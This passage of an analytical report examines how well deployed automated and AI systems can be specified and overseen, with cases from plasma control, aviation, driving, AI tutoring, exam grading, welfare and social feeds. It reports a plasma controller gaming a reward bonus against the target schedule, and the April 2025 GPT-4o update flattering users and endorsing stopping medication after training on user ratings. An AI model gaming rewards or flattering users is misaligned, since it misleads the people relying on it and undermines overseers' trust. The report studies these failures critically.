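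Their controller, which has run only in simulation, also had to move the plasma off the inner wall at some point. Because a controller could earn a good reward without ever attempting this move, they added a bonus for making it. Almost every version they trained then stretched the plasma much faster around that moment than the target schedule specified. They argue that this makes the transition smoother and more stable, but an operator who wanted the schedule followed would call it an error. In 1,024 test scenarios, the controller made the move in 86% and held the new shape to the end in 58%.

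Performance and stability can conflict as well. *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) explains that hotter, denser plasmas yield more energy but are less stable. Its method found stabilising settings in four of eight live experiments on the DIII-D tokamak.

Particle accelerators raise the same difficulty. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, Anzalone (2026) finds that competing aims are "the norm rather than the exception". At the CEBAF accelerator in Virginia, operators set the electric field strength in each of hundreds of cavities. They want little waste heat and few trips, which are automatic beam shutdowns that prevent damage. *Harnessing the Power of Gradient-Based Simulations for Multi-Objective Optimization in Particle Accelerators* (2024) treats these aims as a trade-off, with the beam's energy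 held within a very small tolerance. Software can compute the best available compromises, but the laboratory has to decide how many extra trips a given reduction in heat is worth.

Results also depend on whether a designer writes an aim as a separate constraint or as one more term in the reward. *Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator controls* (2025) tested both in a simulation of the CEBAF accelerator. Anzalone reports that controllers trained with a separate constraint on energy reached the required range in 88% to 100% of trials, while those trained with an energy penalty in the reward reached it in at most half.

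Learned controllers have worked on real particle accelerators. At the ARES machine in Germany, they tuned the beam about ten times faster than two experienced operators, although the operators ended with a slightly smaller error. At CERN's AWAKE experiment, controllers that had needed a handful of steps took longer or failed when researchers retried them weeks or months later, because the machine had drifted. Anzalone finds that none of the existing deployments has formal safety guarantees.

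### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2017 airlines began flying the Boeing 737 MAX, whose larger engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) was too high, a program called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. MCAS used fixed rules and no machine learning. Its input was a concrete quantity, an angle in degrees measured by a vane on the fuselage. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false angle reading.

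The faulty sensor was only part of the cause. On the Lion Air aircraft, a miscalibrated replacement vane read about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft had a second, working vane, but Boeing had designed MCAS to use one vane at a time and to act again after the pilots had corrected it. During development, Boeing had also increased how far each activation could move the tail. These specification errors would have been in the software even if both vanes had worked, though they would have done no harm until one failed.

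Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the unwanted tail movement but not the other alarms that a failed vane would set off. Boeing therefore assumed that pilots would respond faster and more reliably than they might when facing several warnings at once. In the terms Krentsel and colleagues use for software, the missing cross-check was a requirement gap and the unrealistic test was a model gap.

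Boeing also told pilots too little. It left MCAS out of their manual, and the warning for disagreement between the two vanes worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Better disclosure might have saved the Lion Air flight. A day earlier, another crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moves the tail, and landed safely. Disclosure alone did not save the Ethiopian flight, though. Boeing had told airlines about MCAS after the first crash, and the crew switched off the motor, but they could not move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying and turned the motor back on.

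The redesigned MCAS software compares readings from both angle-of-attack vanes, stays off if they disagree, and acts only once each time the angle rises too far. Regulators also required new pilot training. These changes did not make the angle easier to measure. A regulator who graded the original MCAS by whether it had a numerical target that an instrument could read would have rated it easy to specify.

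### Automated driving

Crashes per mile are easy to count and compare. A 2025 study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without anyone at the wheel, up to January of that year. It compared them with human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo employs the researchers, and its fleet and software have changed since, but the differences are large.

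The comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the study does not show how the cars compare with careful, sober drivers. It also provides little evidence about deaths. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause fewer than one over the distance in the study. Even cars with twice that death rate would have had a fair chance of covering the distance without killing anyone.

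Crash figures leave out some of what driverless cars do wrong. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department complained that the cars were blocking its crews. A car that stops in front of a fire engine has not crashed, and it may have stopped because its software treats stopping as the safe choice. Courtesy is even harder to score, because how far a car should edge into a crossing, or how long it should wait for a hesitant cyclist, depends on local habit and on what the other person seems to intend.

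Lawful driving can be only partly specified. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and cameras on the buses can record anyone who does not. By late 2025, Austin's school district had reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, and Waymo recalled its software to correct the fault. The law was clear and the violations were easy to check, though a count of injuries would not have included any of them. But a traffic code cannot list every situation in which a driver should break one of its rules, for example by crossing a solid line to get around a fallen tree.

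A sensible general rule can also go badly wrong in a situation its designers did not foresee. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its software required after the kind of collision it had detected, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane. The car's speed, position and distance from the kerb were measurable, but its software had not detected that she was underneath.

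### Measurement, trade-offs and harm

These cases support the claim that operators can often check physical outcomes and, when the check is quick, hand control back to a simpler system, as both cooling projects arranged. They don't support the broader claim about physical laws. A laboratory must still decide how to weigh heat against interruptions, and engineers may still miss hazards. Nor do physical laws limit the harm from bad settings, which a cooling plant can often tolerate for a few minutes but an aircraft close to the ground cannot.

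A single grade for "physical control" would hide most of what a regulator needs to know. Success was easy to check but hard to specify for the cooling controller. The plasma's height was easy to specify and check, but mistakes were dangerous. MCAS seemed easy to specify and check until someone asked what it would do with a false reading. Any grade for specification difficulty should include that question. Even with a good answer, severity would need a separate assessment, as it already gets in different ways under industrial safety levels and the EU's test for infrastructure controllers.

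### Failures that go unreported

Successful deployments show that a learned controller can work at a particular site with particular safeguards, but not how often such projects succeed. Of the 28 control studies that Ullah and colleagues reviewed, 18 used only simulation and five reached physical hardware or a working facility. They also cite a review of learned climate control in which fewer than a quarter of the studies reached a real building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from Luo and colleagues as two live field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

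Short trials are also poor evidence about rare failures. The 737 MAX, for example, carried passengers for some 17 months before its first fatal crash. Zhan and colleagues report no violations of safety or operating limits in 2,000 hours. If violations occur independently and at a constant rate, that result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one every 670 hours.

Companies have little reason to publish a trial that saved nothing or that operators abandoned as too troublesome. Even published successes can be hard to check. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted Google's early claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Cruise's failure became public because it happened on a city street and the company needed a state permit, which California suspended within weeks. General Motors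 stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. An operator who switches off a learned controller in a private plant room usually doesn't have to tell anyone, so the share of such projects that fail is unknown.

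## What trials and deployed systems show in education

Nobody can measure learning directly, the way operators meter a cooling plant. Teachers infer it from what pupils do later, ideally without help and on an unfamiliar problem. Many benefits of schooling appear years later, in a degree course or a job, and are hard to trace to one teacher or piece of software. Schools also pursue several aims, and parents disagree about how much each matters.

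Test scores stand in for most of these aims. AI tutors make scores a less reliable proxy, because a tutor can raise a pupil's score by doing the pupil's work.

### A trial that took the tutor away

In the autumn of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two AI tutors in maths lessons at a large high school in Turkey. Their paper, first titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

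Nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session a teacher went over a topic on the board, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Every exam problem tested the same idea as one of the practice problems. The practice and exam scores both counted towards pupils' grades, so they had a reason to want a high practice score beyond preparing for the exam.

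The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of help during practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others could also use GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4 with an instruction to act as a tutor. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which ran the same model with safeguards. Its instructions included the correct solution to each problem, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and a direction to give hints instead of answers.

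The table adds the estimated effect of each tutor to the average score of the classes without AI, out of 100.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged. The margin of error on GPT Tutor's exam result runs from a loss of about three points to a gain of about two, so its safeguards seem to have removed the harm to exam scores without clearly improving them.

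A developer who judged these products by practice scores would have correctly preferred GPT Tutor to GPT Base, but would have wrongly concluded that both were far better than a textbook. Nobody had trained either tutor to raise practice scores. The pupils themselves optimised for those scores, and their most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?"

GPT Base also made many errors, answering correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers gave it each practice problem ten times. Yet pupils did not lose clearly more exam marks on the problems where it made more reasoning errors, and its arithmetic errors were only weakly linked to their losses. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils did worse mainly because they used the tool as a crutch. Wrong answers, which are easy to specify and check, therefore did less damage than pupils' reliance on the tool, which is hard to specify.

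Pupils who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better than they had. A regulator who relied on complaints or satisfaction surveys would have missed the problem.

A regulator would put GPT Base and GPT Tutor in the same tier whether it sorted systems by purpose or by how hard it is to specify success. The same is true of the best and worst agents in Gray Swan's tests. GPT Base and GPT Tutor differed in a few paragraphs of instructions, which an inspector could have read.

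The trial also shows that checking an AI tutor for harm need not take a school year. The researchers found the harm within a single session by giving pupils an exam without their laptops. But pupils took the exam only minutes after using the tutor, so the results provide little evidence of what they remembered in the spring. The trial was also limited to one school and used a model that is now old.

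### Why other trials found gains

Several trials since then have found that pupils do well with AI tutors, but the researchers compared the tutors with different alternatives.

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi report a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who had help from LearnLM, a model adapted for teaching, solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had chatted only with human tutors. Problems on a later topic test understanding better than a repeat of the practice problems would. The result suggests that the model can match a human tutor, but it doesn't show how much either adds to a textbook, because every pupil in the comparison had a tutor of some kind. The sample is also small, and both organisations have an interest in the outcome.

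*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate courses, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI tutors planned the lessons and wrote the practice problems. Students gained about as much from AI as from human tutoring, within a margin of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is wide enough to hide a modest difference. People studying for the GRE mostly want a higher GRE score, so the proxy nearly matches the objective, more closely than it does in school algebra.

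*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI platform called Medly with ordinary revision for GCSE science, the exams that English pupils take at about sixteen. Pupils with access to Medly averaged 13.95 marks on the final test, against 11.39 for the others, a gain of a third of a standard deviation. However, 30.7% of the pupils who took the first test did not take the final one, and the comparison group lost more pupils (33.2%) than the Medly group (27.7%). If the pupils who left differed from those who stayed, the true effect could be larger or smaller. The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a well-organised revision programme.

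*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the AI's effect. More than 6,000 pupils in Tennessee used the same maths software, with videos, exercises and worked solutions, and the researchers gave a random half of them an AI tutor that avoided direct answers. They also required some pupils, chosen at random, to get three questions in a row right before moving on. All the pupils were due to take a test a week later.

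The three-in-a-row rule is a precise proxy. Software can apply it without error, and teachers often treat a run of correct answers as a sign of mastery. In the first exercise, the rule raised the share of pupils who got three correct answers in a row by 28.7 percentage points. Pupils attempted 4.6 more questions on average and got 1.2 more right. The rule alone produced no clear gain in the test a week later.

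The AI tutor had almost the opposite effect on practice. Pupils who had it completed about one fewer question in the first exercise and spent longer on each, but they recovered from mistakes more successfully. A school that judged the software by how much work pupils completed would have switched the tutor off. Among pupils who also had to follow the three-in-a-row rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the delayed question for the first exercise. The gain was only marginally significant, and these pupils did no better on the matching question from a topic they had not practised.

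The trials are consistent with the Turkish result. The harm in the Turkish trial came from a chatbot that handed out answers, and the version with safeguards, GPT Tutor, did no measurable harm. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that pupils may have lost interest in GPT Tutor once they realised it would not solve the problems for them, which would explain why it did not help. Their own tutor gave pupils a reason to stay engaged, because copying one answer was not enough to pass the next two questions.

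The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026), a September review of research on generative AI in education, similarly finds better results when pupils use the technology to extend their own thinking and worse results when they take its output at face value. In *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026), the Commission adds that tools built for education generally teach better than general-purpose ones. It also cites data showing that four in ten people aged 16 to 24 in the EU used generative AI for formal education in 2025. Many of them presumably used something closer to GPT Base than to GPT Tutor.

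The Commission writes that PISA 2025, an international survey of fifteen-year-olds, confirmed the result, but the survey is weaker evidence than the trials. According to the OECD's *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use, reading skills and learning* (2026), higher-performing students tend to be those who do not use AI. This may be because strong students need less help, which a survey cannot rule out. The European Commission's *When AI meets classroom* (2025) provides more direct evidence from an experiment in Brussels and Seville. It describes limited retention among pupils who had used a chatbot and calls for studies that follow understanding over a longer period. None of these trials shows whether pupils still understood the material months later.

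### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of COVID-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have achieved and to rank the pupils in each subject. A statistical model, which used no machine learning, then predicted the spread of grades at each school from its past results, adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams. Pupils received those grades in the order their teachers had ranked them.

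Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) lists the aims of the process, chiefly to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved. The education secretary had also directed Ofqual to keep the national distribution of grades similar, as far as possible, to that of previous years.

These two aims differ in how easily anyone can check them. Ofqual could add up the national results and compare them with the previous year's before releasing them. But nobody could check whether an individual pupil had received the right grade, because the exam that would have determined it never took place.

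The model did well on the aim that Ofqual could check. In 2019, about 25% of entries for A levels, which decide most school-leavers' university places, were graded A or above. Teachers' estimates would have raised that share to 37.7%, but the model brought it down to 27.6% by lowering 39.1% of the teachers' grades, or about 281,000. It lowered 35.6% by one grade and 3.5% by two or more, and raised only 2.2%.

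Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had estimated how pupils would perform on a good day, but some pupils would not have had one. Many of the reductions therefore probably brought pupils closer to the grade they would have earned, though nobody can say which reductions did.

Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it predicted more than 90% of grades to within one grade of the real result. An error of one grade may be reasonable when describing national results, but not when deciding one pupil's future.

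The model also treated pupils differently for reasons that had nothing to do with their work. The best pupil in years at a school with poor past results could rank first and still be limited to the highest grade predicted for that school. Ofqual considered giving credit to schools whose results had been improving but decided against it because few schools had shown a steady trend. In groups of fewer than 15 pupils, where the statistics were unreliable, the model gave more weight to teachers' generous estimates. Small groups were common in music and rare in maths. The share of music entries at grade A or above was 17.5 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction, compared with 0.4 points in maths.

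People disagreed about whether the model had favoured better-off pupils. Carr (2020), in *A-level results 2020*, reported that poorer pupils' grades had fallen more. Ofqual replied in *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) that the adjustments were similar overall, but larger for better-off pupils at the top grades and for poorer pupils at the lower ones. Both can be true, since the answer depends on which grades one compares.

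Ofqual had sought agreement beforehand through a public consultation. 89% of respondents supported its list of aims, but only 54% supported giving more weight to statistical predictions than to teachers' estimates. People can easily endorse both stable standards and fair individual grades before they have to give up one for the other. A regulator that measured specification difficulty by asking people whether they agreed with a list of aims would have rated this system as easy to specify.

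Within days of the results, the government abandoned the calculated grades. FE News' *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that pupils kept the higher of their teacher's estimate and the calculated grade. This must have left at least 37.7% of A-level entries at grade A or above, so the government gave up the one aim the model had largely met.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which gave middle school pupils a score from 0 to 100 for their chance of finishing high school on time. The department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar pupils in earlier years had finished on time. The system used attendance, suspensions, changes of school, test results and demographic data. It labelled each pupil as low, moderate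 or high risk, and counsellors could use the labels to decide whom to help first.

Predicting graduation is a well-specified task because the state records who graduates, so predictions can be checked against outcomes several years later. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) did this with nearly a decade of data on more than 200,000 pupils. About 97% of pupils labelled low-risk had graduated on time, compared with 70% of those labelled high-risk and about 90% of pupils statewide. The predictions therefore sorted pupils well, although most "high-risk" pupils still graduated on time.

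The system's purpose was to help more pupils graduate, and accuracy cannot show whether it did. If schools had helped every low-scoring pupil graduate, the predictions would have looked badly wrong. To estimate the benefit, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and below the cutoff between two risk labels, who were almost identical apart from the label. Being in the higher-risk group may have raised a pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2% to a rise of 12%, so the system may have helped a good deal or not at all.

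Earlier trials of similar systems were not much more encouraging. In a trial of 73 schools in three Midwestern states, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grade averages. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

A warning can help only if someone knows what to do about it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that Wisconsin gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record how schools responded. Without that record, the department could not tell a bad prediction from a good one followed by an ineffective response.

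Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in Wisconsin. The state could have used only information about schools and districts to choose pupils who were at least as suitable for help, more cheaply and with less personal data. The researchers warn that this may not hold in places with different patterns of segregation. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site that had investigated the system, that the school-level approach was also "much more actionable".

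Labels may do harm that graduation rates do not capture. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former pupil from Milwaukee objected that the system was not giving children a chance: "you're already labeling them". Two interviews are too few to show how common that feeling was, but the measure of success did not include it at all. In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts that it was pausing the system while it explored tools that better met the needs of schools and pupils.

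The contrast with England complicates the idea that failure is easier to detect when goals are precise. England's model came under attack as soon as pupils opened their results, because each of them could compare the calculated grade with a teacher's opinion. Wisconsin's predictions were easier to verify, yet the system ran for more than a decade without anyone establishing whether it worked, and no pupil could see what would have happened without a warning.

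### Exact tasks and vague aims

How precisely success can be specified in education varies, even within a single school. Everyone agrees that 7 × 8 is 56, and a program can check a pupil's answer instantly, but examiners may differ on how to mark an essay. Ofqual draws a related distinction between exams with many questions of varying difficulty, which pupils answer correctly or not, and exams with a few open-ended tasks, where the quality of the response matters.

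The cases in this section vary just as widely. The entries below are judgements, but most of the differences are large.

| Task | Can someone state success precisely? | When can someone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark arithmetic | Yes | At once |
| Raise a GRE score | Yes | At the next test |
| Keep national grades stable | Yes | Before releasing them |
| Predict on-time graduation | Yes | Years later |
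| Raise the graduation rate | Yes | Years later, with a comparison group |
| Give the grade a cancelled exam would have produced | Yes | Never |
| Teach algebra | Only partly | Partly the same day, more fully months later |

One grade for the whole domain would therefore be wrong for much of it. Nearly every task in the table has a precise goal, but checking whether the goal has been met, or deciding how much it should count against other goals, is often harder than stating it.

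*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference in effects between disciplines or types of learning task. This is some evidence against expecting the type of task to matter much, and a reason not to assume that AI will teach exact subjects better than vague ones. But the paper uses broad task types, such as solving problems and acquiring knowledge, and compares how much students learned, not how long failures went unnoticed, so it does not test whether exact tasks are easier to oversee.

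Exact tasks usually serve less exact aims. The Tennessee software marked every answer correctly, but a rule based on those marks did not improve learning by itself. Checking the marks is enough when a teacher uses software to mark arithmetic and save an hour's work. But if the school uses the same marks to decide which pupils leave the advanced class, someone also has to judge whether a week of sums is a fair basis for that decision, which an answer key can't settle.

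How hard success is to specify therefore depends on both the task and how people use its result. If a regulator looked only at the task, providers would have a reason to divide their products into harmless pieces. The maker of an algebra tutor could describe it as a program that marks answers and selects the next exercise, both of which an inspector can check, and never mention students' understanding. Considering the use as well would close that loophole, but the regulator would then be asking what the system is for, which is how the EU already assigns its tiers.

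## What deployed systems show in welfare, health and online services

American health systems have used software that predicts medical bills to choose patients for extra care. It predicted the bills well, but bills are a poor guide to how ill a patient is.

### Medical bills and medical need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to help choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examines how one of the most widely used products worked at a large academic hospital. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor et al., 2023) identifies the product as ImpactPro, made by Optum.

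The objective was to give places to the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can observe that in advance, so health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most. The developer then used the next year's medical costs as a proxy for sickness, since insurers already record them.

The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues link this gap to barriers such as transport and child care, and to lower trust and unequal treatment. Because they cost less, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white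 patients. Removing that difference would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
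|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three outcomes are precise numbers that a hospital can look up, and the choice between them depends partly on the programme's aims. One aim was to save money, and the first model identifies the most expensive patients.

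The software referred patients in the top 45% of scores to their doctors, who were supposed to provide a check. The doctors saw background information and could recommend patients for the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health from the same group would have produced 26.9%. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated this product and nine others, but it judged them by how well they predicted costs.

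Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they had the software's inputs, objective and scores together with the patients' health records, a combination outsiders rarely get. The manufacturer confirmed the result on 3.7 million patients, among whom Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability*, reports a method for choosing between cost and health outcomes using only 1,024 patients' records, so such checks need not require large datasets.

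### Australia's Robodebt

Australia calculates many welfare benefits by the fortnight, so what someone is owed depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The government began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. According to ANU Reporter, the Australian National University's magazine, it then based the "debt" on the difference between this average and the income the person had reported while on benefits.

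Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Their income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the real rules, benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging therefore makes it look as though the person was overpaid by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, and they receive a demand for A$5,850 although they owe nothing.

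Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme for a later royal commission, wrote on Austaxpolicy that averaging assumed people earned a stable income through the year. That was unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the government used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the rules on income.

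The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The amount raised is presumably larger than the amount recovered because some people never paid. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

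The scheme ran for four years despite oversight. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging, but the government continued the scheme until 2019, when the Federal Court ruled it unlawful. The fault was not hard to find, since tribunal members found it case by case and Whiteford warned about it in 2017.

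Robodebt had a large specification gap but little specification difficulty. A person's entitlement legally depended on what they had earned in each fortnight, which payslips or bank records could often show. The government instead used an average calculated from annual income, which was easier to obtain, and left people to prove it wrong. A regulator who put precise, checkable calculations in a lightly regulated tier would have put Robodebt there.

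The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes reclaiming public benefits, so a system like Robodebt would count as high-risk if classified by purpose alone. But the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so the Act would probably not cover a scheme that simply divided annual income by 26.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies can't easily observe whether users got what they came for, so their software ranks posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. Gilbert and colleagues report that YouTube met its goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, and that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of views. For a company that sells advertising, viewing time may be close to the real objective.

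In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared engagement with what users say they want. In February 2023 they had about 800 Twitter users rate posts that the ranking software had chosen for them and posts from a chronological feed. Of the political posts the software chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the software's choices overall, but not its political ones.

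Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced anger and hostility, but it also tended to favour posts from the user's own political side. A feed that gives people what they ask for may therefore still not serve democracy well. Using a survey instead of engagement would replace one proxy with another and leave the purpose of the feed undecided.

The evidence of lasting harm is weaker. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent less time on the apps and saw more political and untrustworthy content, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. The researchers detected no significant change in political polarisation.

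Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the ranking more selectively in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, a browser extension moved hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers. This shifted their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect was modest, but a platform ranks posts for far more people and for much longer.

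Companies sometimes know that their proxy is poor. In November 2020 the *New York Times* reported that Facebook had surveyed users about whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", then trained software to predict the answers. Ranking the "bad" posts lower worked in early tests, but people opened the app less often. Facebook adopted a weaker version that did not have this effect. At that time Facebook was mainly overseeing itself, and it stood to lose from a stronger correction.

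### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Within days users posted conversations in which the model praised foolish business plans and supported people who said they had stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

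OpenAI wanted a more helpful assistant and, among other changes, added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It also acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Such responses could harm people who came to the chatbot in distress, though nobody has published a count of those affected.

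Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The testers' vague impressions had pointed to a problem that the exact scores missed, and OpenAI later said that releasing the update was the wrong decision.

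This episode is a partial exception to the idea that failures last longer when success is hard to specify, since the problem came to light within days. But it was conspicuous, and hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each week. A milder increase in flattery might have lasted much longer, because people often like being flattered.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers about a personal conflict made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants nevertheless rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, so a developer who trained a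 model on their approval would be training it to flatter.

Developers can reduce flattery once they measure it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. Newer models have since replaced the ones measured, so the figures do not show how much today's assistants flatter. Some users complained that they missed GPT-4o's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Their complaints may reflect a real disagreement about what makes a good assistant or just the appeal of being flattered, and a satisfaction score cannot distinguish the two.

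### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues propose a category of systems that spans fields such as health, hiring and criminal justice. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They argue that such systems should be considered illegitimate unless the developer can show otherwise. At present, critics usually have to prove that a system does harm.

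"Against Predictive Optimization" raises seven objections to basing decisions about people on predictions of what they will do. The first is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, as may have happened with Wisconsin's dropout warnings. Another is the specification gap between what is measured and what matters. Courts, for example, use re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, although police arrest some groups more readily than others. The training data may also come from a different population. In some places that used one American pretrial risk tool, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in the tool's training data, which led courts to detain too many people.

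The remaining objections are that social outcomes are hard to predict, that errors affect some groups more than others, that people cannot effectively challenge decisions, and that people adapt to the measure. As an example of the last, a proposed US scheme would have allocated kidneys by predicted years of life after a transplant. Wang and colleagues note that it would have given patients less reason to look after their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed younger would have been more likely to get a transplant. This was one reason the proposal failed.

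"Against Predictive Optimization" reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization and examined eight closely, including ImpactPro. It found concrete or partial evidence for every one of its objections in all eight cases. But it chose those cases for their serious consequences and wide use, and the "partial" evidence could come from a similar system or from the paper's own analysis. The findings show that the objections deserve an answer, but they don't show how often such systems fail.

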